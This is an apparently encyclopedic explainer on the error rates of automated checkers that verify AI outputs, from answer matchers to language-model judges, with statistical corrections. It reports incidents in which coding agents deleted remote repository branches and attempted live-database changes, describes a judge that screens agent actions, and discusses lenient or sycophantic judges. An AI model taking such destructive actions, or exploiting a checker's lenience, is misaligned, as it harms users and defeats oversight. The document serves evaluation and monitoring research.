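# Error rates and complacency of automated checkers used to verify AI outputs

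## What are automated checkers, and in what ways can they be wrong?

An automated checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects an AI system's output without a person looking at it. The output may be an answer, a computer program, a mathematical proof or an action that an AI agent is about to take. Developers use checkers because AI systems produce far more than people can read. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, human graders give the most trusted verdicts but are slow and expensive. However, a checker is itself a program, sometimes another AI model, and has its own faults. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such faults, mainly in checkers used to train language models.

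### Kinds of checker

The simplest kind, the answer matcher, works like the program that marks an online quiz. It extracts the final answer from the AI system's response, converts it to a standard form, compares it with a reference answer written beforehand, and returns a match or a mismatch. The comparison may go character by character, allow a numerical tolerance or use algebra. Programmers write these rules by hand, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The strictest version, exact match, requires the two strings to be identical. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends it for jobs like sorting tweets into positive, negative and neutral, where each answer has only one spelling. Exact match can wrongly reject correct answers in mathematics, because "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings.

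A test suite checks a program by running it. Suppose an AI system has repaired a login page that used to let in anyone who left the password blank. One test submits an empty password and passes only if the page rejects it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, uses tests like this and counts a repair only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that passed before. A suite covers only the inputs its writer thought of, so a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs.

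A proof checker takes a mathematical statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and checks whether the proof follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a student can enter the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even, along with a proof, and Lean either accepts the proof or reports an error. A core component called the kernel performs the final check.

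Developers build a trained classifier by collecting examples that people have labelled and adjusting a model until its outputs fit the labels, rather than by writing out rules. An email spam filter is a familiar example. The classifier gives each new input a score, and the developers choose the threshold for rejection. In AI work, the input might be a chatbot's reply or a single step in a longer piece of reasoning.

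The last kind of checker is the language-model judge, a language model instructed to assess whether an output is correct or acceptable. A shop might use one to check whether its support chatbot explained a refund clearly to an angry customer, which can't be determined by comparing strings. The prompt contains the output, the criteria (often called a rubric) and sometimes a reference answer, and the judge returns a verdict. Anthropic says these graders are flexible but cost more than ordinary code, can return different verdicts on the same input, and need calibration against human graders.

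The literature often groups the last two kinds together. Gupta and Joshi, for instance, call both prompted judges and specially trained checking models "model-based verifiers". One practical difference is that a judge's criteria are written in its instructions, which anyone can read and edit, whereas changing a classifier's criteria usually requires new labels and more training.

### Where developers use them

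The oldest use is scoring benchmarks, fixed sets of problems on which developers compare AI systems. A system's score is the share of its responses that the checker passes, so the checker's mistakes directly affect the published results. A company that runs a chatbot may also place a checker between the model and the user to block replies that break the company's rules.

In training, the checker's verdict becomes a reward. Typically, the model writes several responses to the same problem, the checker gives each a one or a zero, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored above the group's average. The procedure has no other information about which responses are correct. As Gupta and Joshi point out, it therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

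The newest use of checkers is to review an agent's actions before they are carried out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that hands most of these decisions to a checker. Reading files and editing inside the project folder need no approval. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a language model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot influence its decision. Anthropic calls this component a classifier, but it is a language-model judge, since it consists of the company's Sonnet 4.6 model following a written prompt. In past incidents logged by the company, agents had deleted remote branches of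 a code repository after misreading an instruction, and had attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later announced that the mode had become standard on several subscription plans.

### False acceptance and false rejection

An output is right or wrong, and the checker accepts or rejects it, which gives four cases. This table shows invented counts for a checker that has judged 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong.

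| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepts** | correct acceptance: 54 | false acceptance: 10 |
| **Checker rejects** | false rejection: 6 | correct rejection: 30 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects, here 6 of 60, or 10%. Each rate is calculated from one column of the table, while accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is calculated from both. It is (54 + 30) / 100, or 84%. Accuracy therefore depends on the base rate of errors, which is the share of outputs that were wrong before checking (40% here). When that share is small, a checker can have high accuracy and still accept most of the wrong outputs.

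Youden's J is a single number that avoids this dependence. It equals one minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate, so the invented checker has a J of 1 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.65. A perfect checker has a J of one. A checker that accepts everything has a J of zero, because its false acceptance rate is one and its false rejection rate is zero. A checker that accepts 70% of outputs at random also has a J of zero. When J is zero, the verdict gives no information about whether the output is right.

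Most sources use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but some give them the opposite meanings from others. A "positive" is whatever the checker is meant to find. Researchers who grade answers are looking for correct ones, so in Gupta and Joshi a false positive is a wrong answer that earned a reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows the same convention. Anthropic's auto mode checker looks for dangerous actions, so in Anthropic's account a false positive is a harmless action that was blocked, and a false negative is a dangerous action that got through. The meaning of "recall", the share of positives that a checker finds, also differs. For an answer matcher it is usually the share of correct answers accepted, which is one minus the false rejection rate. For auto mode it is the share of dangerous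 actions stopped, which is one minus the false acceptance rate. Anyone who compares figures from the two literatures without converting them will confuse false acceptances with false rejections.

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. A stricter classifier threshold, for example, stops more wrong outputs but also more right ones. The same trade-off appears in checkers with two stages. *TinyV* (Xu et al., 2025) adds a small language model that re-examines only an answer matcher's rejections, to recover correct answers. Anthropic's auto mode similarly has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders only what the first one flagged. Because these second stages can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, false rejections fall while false acceptances either stay level or rise. Anthropic found that its second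 stage let a few more dangerous actions through.

Which error is worse depends on what the checker is used for. When auto mode blocks a harmless command, the agent usually finds another way with one retry, but a wrongly approved deletion may be permanent. On a benchmark, false rejections make a system's score too low and false acceptances make it too high.

### When the checker was told to check the wrong thing

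A checker can also work perfectly and still give a bad verdict if its reference answer is wrong or the problem is badly stated. Fixing these specification errors means correcting the answer or the problem statement, because a better checker would only apply the mistake more reliably.

Anthropic reports a case where both the checker and the tasks were faulty. Its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. The grader compared answers too rigidly, marking "96.12" wrong where the reference was "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made the expected result impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive software setup around the model, the score rose to 95%. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell how much of the increase came from fixing the grader.

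Other cases in the same guide are pure specification errors, in which the tests ran as written but didn't match the instructions. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at the command line, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that it had told agents to reach a certain score on some tasks when the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction lost marks.

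The distinction is clearest in proof checking, because the checker itself is so dependable. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that Lean's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, not that the statement captures the problem its author had in mind. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a statement written with natural numbers where the author meant integers can change its meaning without any warning. Another benchmark problem had contradictory assumptions, and because anything follows from a contradiction, a trivial proof was enough.

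Sometimes the mistake is in the original problem, before it is translated into Lean. One problem asks for a proof that the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, but x and u are swapped. For example, x = 1 and y = 4 solve the equation and give u = 2. Then x + u√3 is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3, while the intended expression, u + x√3, is 2 + √3 itself. Because the stated claim is false, a prover that fails to prove it has not made an error.

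In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the checking itself could fail because a bug allowed a proof-search command called "apply?" to report success on a theorem that had never passed ordinary kernel verification. Unlike the swapped variables, this error could be fixed by a software patch, which has since been made.

The line is harder to draw for test suites, because the tests are both the checker and the only precise statement of what the program should do. If a suite has no test for an empty password and passes a program that mishandles one, one can blame the checker for missing the fault or the specification for leaving the case out. Gupta and Joshi count such acceptances as checker errors. They also note that what counts as "right" is a choice. Accepting a correct answer that rests on flawed reasoning is a false acceptance if the aim is sound reasoning, but not if the aim is only a correct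 final answer. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its source states what counted as right and who decided.

### Complacency and bias

Auto mode exists partly because human checkers can become inattentive. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and wrote that people who approve request after request stop looking closely. The figure does not prove inattention, since most requests may well have deserved approval. But researchers who study aviation and other automated work have long had the same worry.

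Automation complacency occurs when an operator expects an automated system to be reliable, monitors it less closely, and so misses its failures. Automation bias occurs when people use an automated aid's output instead of checking for themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition of automation bias, which covers two errors: following wrong advice (commission) and missing a problem because the aid gave no warning (omission). Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency and bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

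Whether a machine can show either is an open question. The usual criteria for complacency, set out in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, begin with a human operator who monitors less often than they should, and Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. An answer matcher has no attention to divide and applies the same rules to every output. A language-model judge is a less clear case. Its parameters normally stay fixed between verdicts, but each verdict depends on the whole prompt, which may include a record of earlier approvals or another tool's report that it found no problems.

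Liu and Gao (2026) write in *Trusting the Tool* that language models which read a tool's output "are in the position of the human user", and they study such models under the heading of automation bias. This seems a fair description of the models' behaviour, because a researcher can count how often a model goes along with a false report. But the label may not identify the cause. Liu and Gao also cite work on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with views put to them, which could produce the same errors without any lapse in vigilance.

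## Why can a checker with high accuracy still pass most errors?

Accuracy gives every verdict the same weight, so when few outputs are wrong, the verdicts on those few hardly affect it.

To put numbers on this, let t be the share of outputs that are right, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Right outputs make up t of the total, and the checker correctly accepts 1 − r of them. Wrong outputs make up the remaining 1 − t, and the checker correctly rejects 1 − a of them. Adding the two groups of correct verdicts gives

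accuracy = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)(1 − a)

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 answers, 95% of them right, and a checker accepts 75% of the wrong ones and rejects 4% of the right ones.

| | Right (9,500) | Wrong (500) |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepts** | 9,120 | 375 |
| **Checker rejects** | 380 | 125 |

The checker gives the correct verdict 9,245 times, so its accuracy is 92.5%, although three out of four errors get past it. Someone who uses only the accepted answers will want to know how many of those are wrong:

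errors among accepted outputs = (1 − t)a / [(1 − t)a + t(1 − r)]

Of the 9,495 answers the checker accepted, 375 were wrong, or 3.9%. Without a checker, 5% would have been wrong, so the checker lowered the error rate by about one percentage point but also rejected 380 correct answers. A program that accepted every answer would catch no errors, yet its accuracy would be 95%, higher than the checker's.

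A checker has higher accuracy than a program that accepts everything only if more than half of its rejections are correct. Here, about a quarter are (125 of 505). Such a checker may still be worth having where a missed error does far more harm than a false rejection, even though rejecting four outputs to stop one bad one lowers accuracy.

### When errors are rare

Even a very good checker produces mostly false alarms if errors are rare enough. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are wrong, and a checker misjudges 1% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the right ones. It rejects 99 of the 100 wrong outputs, but also 999 of the 99,900 right ones. A person who follows up all 1,098 rejections will find that only 99, about 9%, are real errors.

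Tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers have this problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates how they would perform if 2% of references were fabricated, a rate it describes as realistic for a publication venue. About 16% of the references flagged by the best two tools, one of them the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be fabricated. The figure would be 10–11% for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, about 4% for GPT-5.1, and under 3% for several open-weight models that catch most fabrications. Flagging references at random would give 2%. The paper recommends tools with few false alarms when fabrications are rare and reviewers are short of time, and tools that catch more fabrications when missing one would have serious consequences or people will check the flags anyway.

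False alarms also distort estimates of how common errors are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a case in which 0.1% of posts break a platform's rules and a language model wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. About half of the flagged posts are harmless. If the model also finds 90% of the real violations, the measured rate is about 90% too high. The missed violations barely affect this estimate because there are so few to miss.

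For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a language-model judge. They make the same criticism of F1, a common score that combines the share of items labelled positive that really are positive with the share of positive items that are labelled positive. F1 also depends on which class the researcher calls positive. For the 10,000 answers above, the same verdicts give an F1 of 96% if "right" is the positive class and 25% if "wrong" is. Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's J or balanced accuracy, which always rank checkers the same way. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of right and wrong outputs that the checker judges correctly. The checker in the table has a J of 0.21 and a balanced accuracy of 60.5%, while a program that accepts everything scores 0 and 50%.

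### Judges that agree too readily

The error rates in that example are close to those of real judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback explaining the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs, which high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled every piece of feedback from six of the models. Feedback counted as invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program, and about 7.5% of it did.

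Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but they also accepted over 75% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias" and note that the small share of invalid feedback hides it. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid feedback and 75% of the invalid feedback would be about 91% accurate on this material.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. At the same base rate, its accuracy would be about 82%. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore prefer the judge that misses three quarters of the errors, even though Gemini has the higher J (0.37 against 0.21).

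Even a majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the panel had to notice an error and the judges often missed the same ones. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past every judge. Jain and colleagues got better results from a "minority veto", which rejects an item if at least four judges object. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

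The veto helps but still lets through more than two thirds of the errors. The number four came from human-labelled data, so a team without labels wouldn't know where to set it. The study covers one task, with judges that newer models have replaced, so its exact rates may not carry over to other work.

The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and the veto did this much better. Its largest error across the six labelled models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. The majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points at first, partly because nearly a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unusable, and 4.8 points after the researchers repaired many of them.

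### Correcting the pass rate

A checker that misses most errors can still give a good estimate of the total because its two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. The raw pass rate p, the share of outputs that the checker accepts, consists of the right outputs it accepts plus the wrong ones it accepts:

p = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

The pass rate equals the true share t when the number of false acceptances happens to equal the number of false rejections. That occurs at t = a / (a + r). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with a = 0.3 and r = 0.1 as their example, for which the crossover is at 0.75. Below that point the judge flatters the model, and above it the judge marks the model down:

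| True share of right outputs | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

Even at the crossover, where the score is exactly right, 15% of the individual verdicts are wrong.

The checker from the start of this section has its crossover at 94.9%, almost exactly the true share of correct answers in the example, 95%. At that share its pass rate is 94.95%, so a developer who compared the two would notice nothing wrong. But if the model got worse and only 80% of its answers were right, the pass rate would fall only to 91.8%, a drop of about three points when the true share had dropped by 15.

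Rearranging the formula shows why:

p = a + t(1 − a − r)

The expression in brackets is Youden's J. Each point of real change moves the pass rate by only J points, here 0.21. The gap between two models shrinks by the same factor if the checker has the same error rates on both. This is one reason to choose checkers by J when comparing models.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve for the true share:

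t = (p − a) / (1 − a − r)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the judge with a = 0.3 and r = 0.1, a raw pass rate of 60% gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%, which is the correct value. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents in production, argues that developers should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the quality figures they report, not just print it alongside them.

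Jain and colleagues built their most accurate method on the same relation. They applied the pass-rate formula to all 196 pairings of a judge with a model that had produced feedback, then found the error rates and true shares that fitted best. Without human labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback made the method as accurate as the veto, and labels for five reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. The method improves the estimate for the whole set, but it can't identify which items are invalid.

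### Finding the errors that got through

The correction needs the false acceptance rate, which is the harder of the two to measure. Most teams look at the answers their checker rejects, since those cause complaints or need action. In the example with 10,000 answers, someone who reviewed all 505 rejections would find 125 real errors and 380 false alarms. They would learn nothing about the 375 errors among the accepted answers, because the 505 rejections would be the same however many errors the checker had missed.

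Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Suppose a biopsy settles whether a patient has cancer, but doctors biopsy only patients who screen positive. Any cancers in the other patients are not counted. Every recorded cancer is therefore one the screening test found, so the test appears to miss none.

Even thorough human review may not fix this if it starts from the checker's own findings. In *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), a paper on judges in biomedical machine learning, reviewers confirmed 22 of the 31 problems proposed to them (71%). That figure covers only the proposed problems, and the reviewers added 79 concerns of their own. The paper still does not calculate a miss rate, partly because nobody had established that the reviewers' search was complete.

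The direct solution is to label a random sample of accepted outputs as well. If a team labelled 200 of the 9,495 accepted answers, it would expect to find about eight errors. That rate suggests about 380 misses among all accepted answers, which, together with the 125 errors among the rejections, gives a false acceptance rate of 75%. With only eight errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 85%. The sample must be random. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that whether an output gets a human label depends neither on the judge's verdict nor on the truth, and reviewing only rejections breaks that assumption. A team can sample accepted and rejected outputs at different rates, but it then has to weight the results accordingly.

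When errors are rare, finding them by random sampling takes a great deal of labeling. In the case with one error per 1,000 outputs, the checker missed one error among nearly 99,000 accepted outputs, and a team could label thousands of those without finding it.

### Planting errors

Alternatively, a tester can take outputs known to be right, introduce a mistake into each, and count how many the checker rejects. The tester then knows the number of errors in advance, however rare errors are in practice.

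A checker may reject an output with a planted error for an unrelated reason, so a rejection does not prove that it found the error. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on records of customer-service agents at work, and included 200 faults that changed what an agent did but not its final reply. One judge saw only the final reply, so it had the same information with and without the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, because it often rejected the same reply when nothing was wrong. It flagged 13 of 17 clean cases involving a full-price refund. A second judge, using the same language model but reading every step, flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Running the checker on each output before and after planting the error, and counting only the difference between the two results, corrects for this problem.

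The supposedly clean outputs may also contain errors. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to induce a particular false claim in answers based on source documents, and checked whether judges flagged the answers that contained it. Sometimes a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the claim, which looked like a false alarm. Human reviewers examined 25 of these cases and found no genuine false alarms. In 22, the judge had found a different, real error. Two came from mistakes in the labels, and one was unclear. Counting these cases as false alarms would have overstated the judges' false rejection rate.

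Errors planted to test a checker may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A checker that catches every swapped minus sign may still miss a subtle gap in an argument. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* points out that planting errors also doesn't show how often errors occur in practice. A careful team would therefore use planted errors to get enough cases, and a random sample of accepted outputs to check that the planted errors resemble the system's actual ones.

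### How many known errors are enough?

Suppose a checker misses 9 of 50 known errors. Its estimated false acceptance rate is 18%, but the result is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 31%. That range is the 95% confidence interval from the Wilson method, which works better than the textbook formula on small samples.

Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take around 230 known errors, and narrowing it to two points would take around 1,400. A team that labels outputs at random must label about 1,000 to find 50 errors if 5% of outputs are wrong, and about 50,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong. Only wrong outputs count towards the false acceptance rate, so a benchmark with thousands of items can give a very precise accuracy but a very rough false acceptance rate.

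By a common rule of thumb, a checker that misses none of n known errors could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n. For 50 errors, that is 6%. *Eval-Pair Matrix* applies the same rule to its 25 apparent false alarms. None proved to be genuine false alarms, but up to about 12% of such cases could be.

### What the corrected estimates guarantee

The calibration set, the human labels used to estimate a and r, is itself a sample, so a corrected pass rate has two sources of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that accounts for both. In simulations with a = 0.3 and r = 0.1, their 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw pass rate almost never did, except near the crossover. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, their intervals contained the true win rate in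 95–99% of trials.

These intervals can be wide. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels bring the width below ten percentage points, but the example is unusually favourable. Its raw pass rate is 30%, the same as the false acceptance rate, so the corrected estimate is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With a raw pass rate of 50%, the same formula and 200 labels give a width of about 21 points, and getting below ten would take roughly 900 labels. On Chatbot Arena, the widths were 18 to 27 points.

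A team with 200 human labels could also skip the judge and report the share of those 200 outputs that were right. Lee and colleagues worked out when adding the judge helps. If its two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, and lower still when the model it judges is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

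The best split of labels between right and wrong outputs depends on which rate is being estimated. To estimate the pass rate precisely, the formula in Lee and colleagues' paper assigns more labels to whichever class contributes more uncertainty. When the raw pass rate is 90% and the two error rates are low and equal, the split is about nine right outputs for every wrong one. Labels on right outputs do not make an estimate of the false acceptance rate any more precise.

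Prediction-powered inference is an alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction. It subtracts the human average from the judge's average verdict on the labelled set, then subtracts that difference from the raw pass rate. Chen and colleagues proved that its estimate is less variable than Rogan–Gladen's, assuming the labelled items are a random sample of the whole. Lee and colleagues found that when the labelled set instead has a different share of right outputs from the set under test, prediction-powered inference becomes biased and Rogan–Gladen does not. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice if a team labels a fresh random sample each time. A team that reuses an old set in which errors were more or less common needs Rogan–Gladen, which also requires that the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

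Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, such as 25%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test first calculates the rejection rate the judge would produce if the model failed exactly 25% of the time, which is r + 0.25 × (1 − a − r). It then lowers this figure to allow for uncertainty in the human labels and in the judge's verdicts, and certifies the model only if the observed rejection rate is below the lowered figure.

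The table below applies their formula to invented judges, with 100 human labels (25 of them for wrong outputs), 10,000 verdicts from the judge and a 5% risk of certifying a bad model. It shows how low the estimated failure rate must be for the model to pass.

| Evidence | Model passes if its estimated failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 17.9% |
| Judge with a = 0.20, r = 0.10 | 17.2% |
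| Judge with a = 0.05, r = 0.05 | 20.9% |
| Judge with a = 0.20, r = 0.10, both known exactly | 24.0% |

The first judge is slightly worse than no judge, despite its 10,000 verdicts, because 100 labels are too few to estimate its error rates precisely. If those rates were known exactly, this judge would be the best option in the table. Feng and colleagues call the difference between these two results the "oracle gap". They found that no practical method closed it, although prediction-powered inference usually came closer than their own test.

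Their guarantee is also weaker than their abstract suggests. In the abstract, they claim to control the error at any sample size, but their theorem limits the risk of certifying a bad model to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks as the samples grow. In their experiments, the risk stayed at about 5%. They warn that the approximation may become unreliable when calibration sets are extremely small or failures are very rare. Very rare failures are common in safety work, where even a small mistake in the false rejection rate would far exceed a limit of one failure in 1,000.

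### When the correction fails

The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any error in the correction's inputs. For example, the agreeable checker has a = 0.75 and r = 0.04. If the model is right half the time, the raw pass rate is 85.5%, and the correction gives 50%. If the developer had wrongly assumed that a was 0.80, the correction would have given 34%.

A team can easily make this mistake if it measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can turn out. It compares two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Gemma was in fact better by 4.8 percentage points. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. It was especially bad at recognising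 Gemma's wrong answers.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction put the wrong model far ahead, with an interval that excluded the true value, and did worse than no correction. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. A refined version of prediction-powered inference picked the right model but overstated its lead. This method works better with weak judges because it relies more on the human labels as J falls.

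Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before applying a correction. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning, but in mathematics it would not have been enough. The judge's J appeared similar for both mathematics models, and the shared correction still made one look clearly better when they were almost equally good. He therefore treats a low or uneven J as a reason to distrust the result, but does not treat a steady J as proof that the result is sound.

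In a conference poster on their method, Lee and colleagues suggest that if the judge's error rates depend on something measurable, such as the length of an answer, developers should group the outputs by it, correct the judge's results for each group separately and average them. Each group then needs its own human labels, including enough wrong outputs to measure how often the judge passes them.

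## How often do answer matchers, tests and proof checkers give the wrong verdict?

Answer matchers, test suites and proof checkers all follow fixed rules, but they tend to make different mistakes. A matcher errs mostly by rejecting right answers, because an answer can be written in more ways than its rules allow for. A test suite accepts wrong programs when it tests too little, and rejects right ones when it checks for details the task doesn't require. A proof checker almost never passes an invalid proof, but a proof it passes may be of the wrong statement.

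### Answer matchers

Suppose the reference answer to a probability question is "1/2", and a model ends its response with "so the probability is 0.5." The matcher first extracts the answer, usually by looking for a marker such as the "boxed" command in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. If the model leaves out the marker, the matcher may find nothing or extract another number. The matcher then normalises the extracted text, for instance by removing spaces and dollar signs, and compares the result with the reference. A string comparison rejects "0.5", while a numerical comparison divides one by two and accepts it. An algebra program can also match equivalent expressions, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1.

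A right answer can fail at any of these steps, but a wrong answer passes only if it gets through all of them and ends up equal to the reference, which seldom happens by chance.

The measurements in *From Accuracy to Robustness* show how lopsided this is. The researchers ran three common matchers on answers from one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. GPT-4o decided which answers were right, and it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000. About 99% or more of the mathematics answers that the matchers accepted were right. The false rejection rates were much worse:

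| Matcher | Mathematics, average of four datasets | Hardest mathematics dataset | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mainly string matching) | 14% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 8% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 7% | 12% | 53% |

One rejected answer was "45°", where the reference was π/4. Another was the written-out formula for the number of ways to choose four things from n, where the reference used the standard symbol. The science questions include physics and finance, where answers follow no common format.

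The 99% figure is precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that are accepted, can be higher than 1%. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right and a matcher with 99% precision accepts 93% of those, it also accepts seven or eight of the 200 wrong answers, or nearly 4%.

*TinyV* reports on 226,000 answers that a matcher called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models judged them again, and both considered 38.5% of them right. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with only one. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not of all responses or of right answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as over 38% of the model's responses. The model that produced the answers had attempted more than 250,000 problems four times each, giving over a million responses. If the matcher accepted most of the rest, and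 did so correctly, its false rejection rate was around 10%, in line with the mathematics figures above.

The most common cause of wrong verdicts was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested matchers on reference answers instead of a model's answers. She rewrote 4,990 of them in ways that could not change their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake.

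| Matcher | Rewrites accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | spaces and punctuation |
| Cascade (string, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% | inputs it could not parse |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | spaces and punctuation |

With its default setting, Math-Verify accepted a correctly typeset ½ but rejected the same fraction when a full stop followed it. Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures with that setting. The string normaliser failed more often on rewrites that swapped fractions and decimals, such as "1/2" and "0.5", and rejected about a quarter of them.

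The scoring partly explains why the string normaliser came top even though the matcher that relied on string matching did worst on real answers. Xin scored each matcher only on the forms of answer it is meant to handle, so the four faced slightly different tests. The string normaliser rejected every unreduced fraction, such as 2/4 for 1/2, but these rejections didn't count because it isn't meant to handle such fractions. About half the rewrites given to Math-Verify's default setting also changed only spaces or punctuation, which may be a far larger share than in real answers. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a matcher will reject a model's answers. Xin also found that Math-Verify's two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so changing one setting in the same library can change a large share of the verdicts.

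She also found in her audit a kind of false acceptance that can't be seen in an average error rate. The cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. If a question asks how many ways some objects can be arranged and the correct answer is 10,000, then 10,001 is wrong.

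### Test suites

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its author mistakenly started the running maximum at zero. The program returns the right result for 3, 8, 5 and for 10, 2, but it returns 0 for −4, −1. It will pass any test suite that doesn't include a list of only negative numbers, and no finite suite can include every list.

Adding tests exposes some of the incorrect programs that pass the original tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in which using 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured success rates by up to 28.9%. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended suite had also rejected correct ones.

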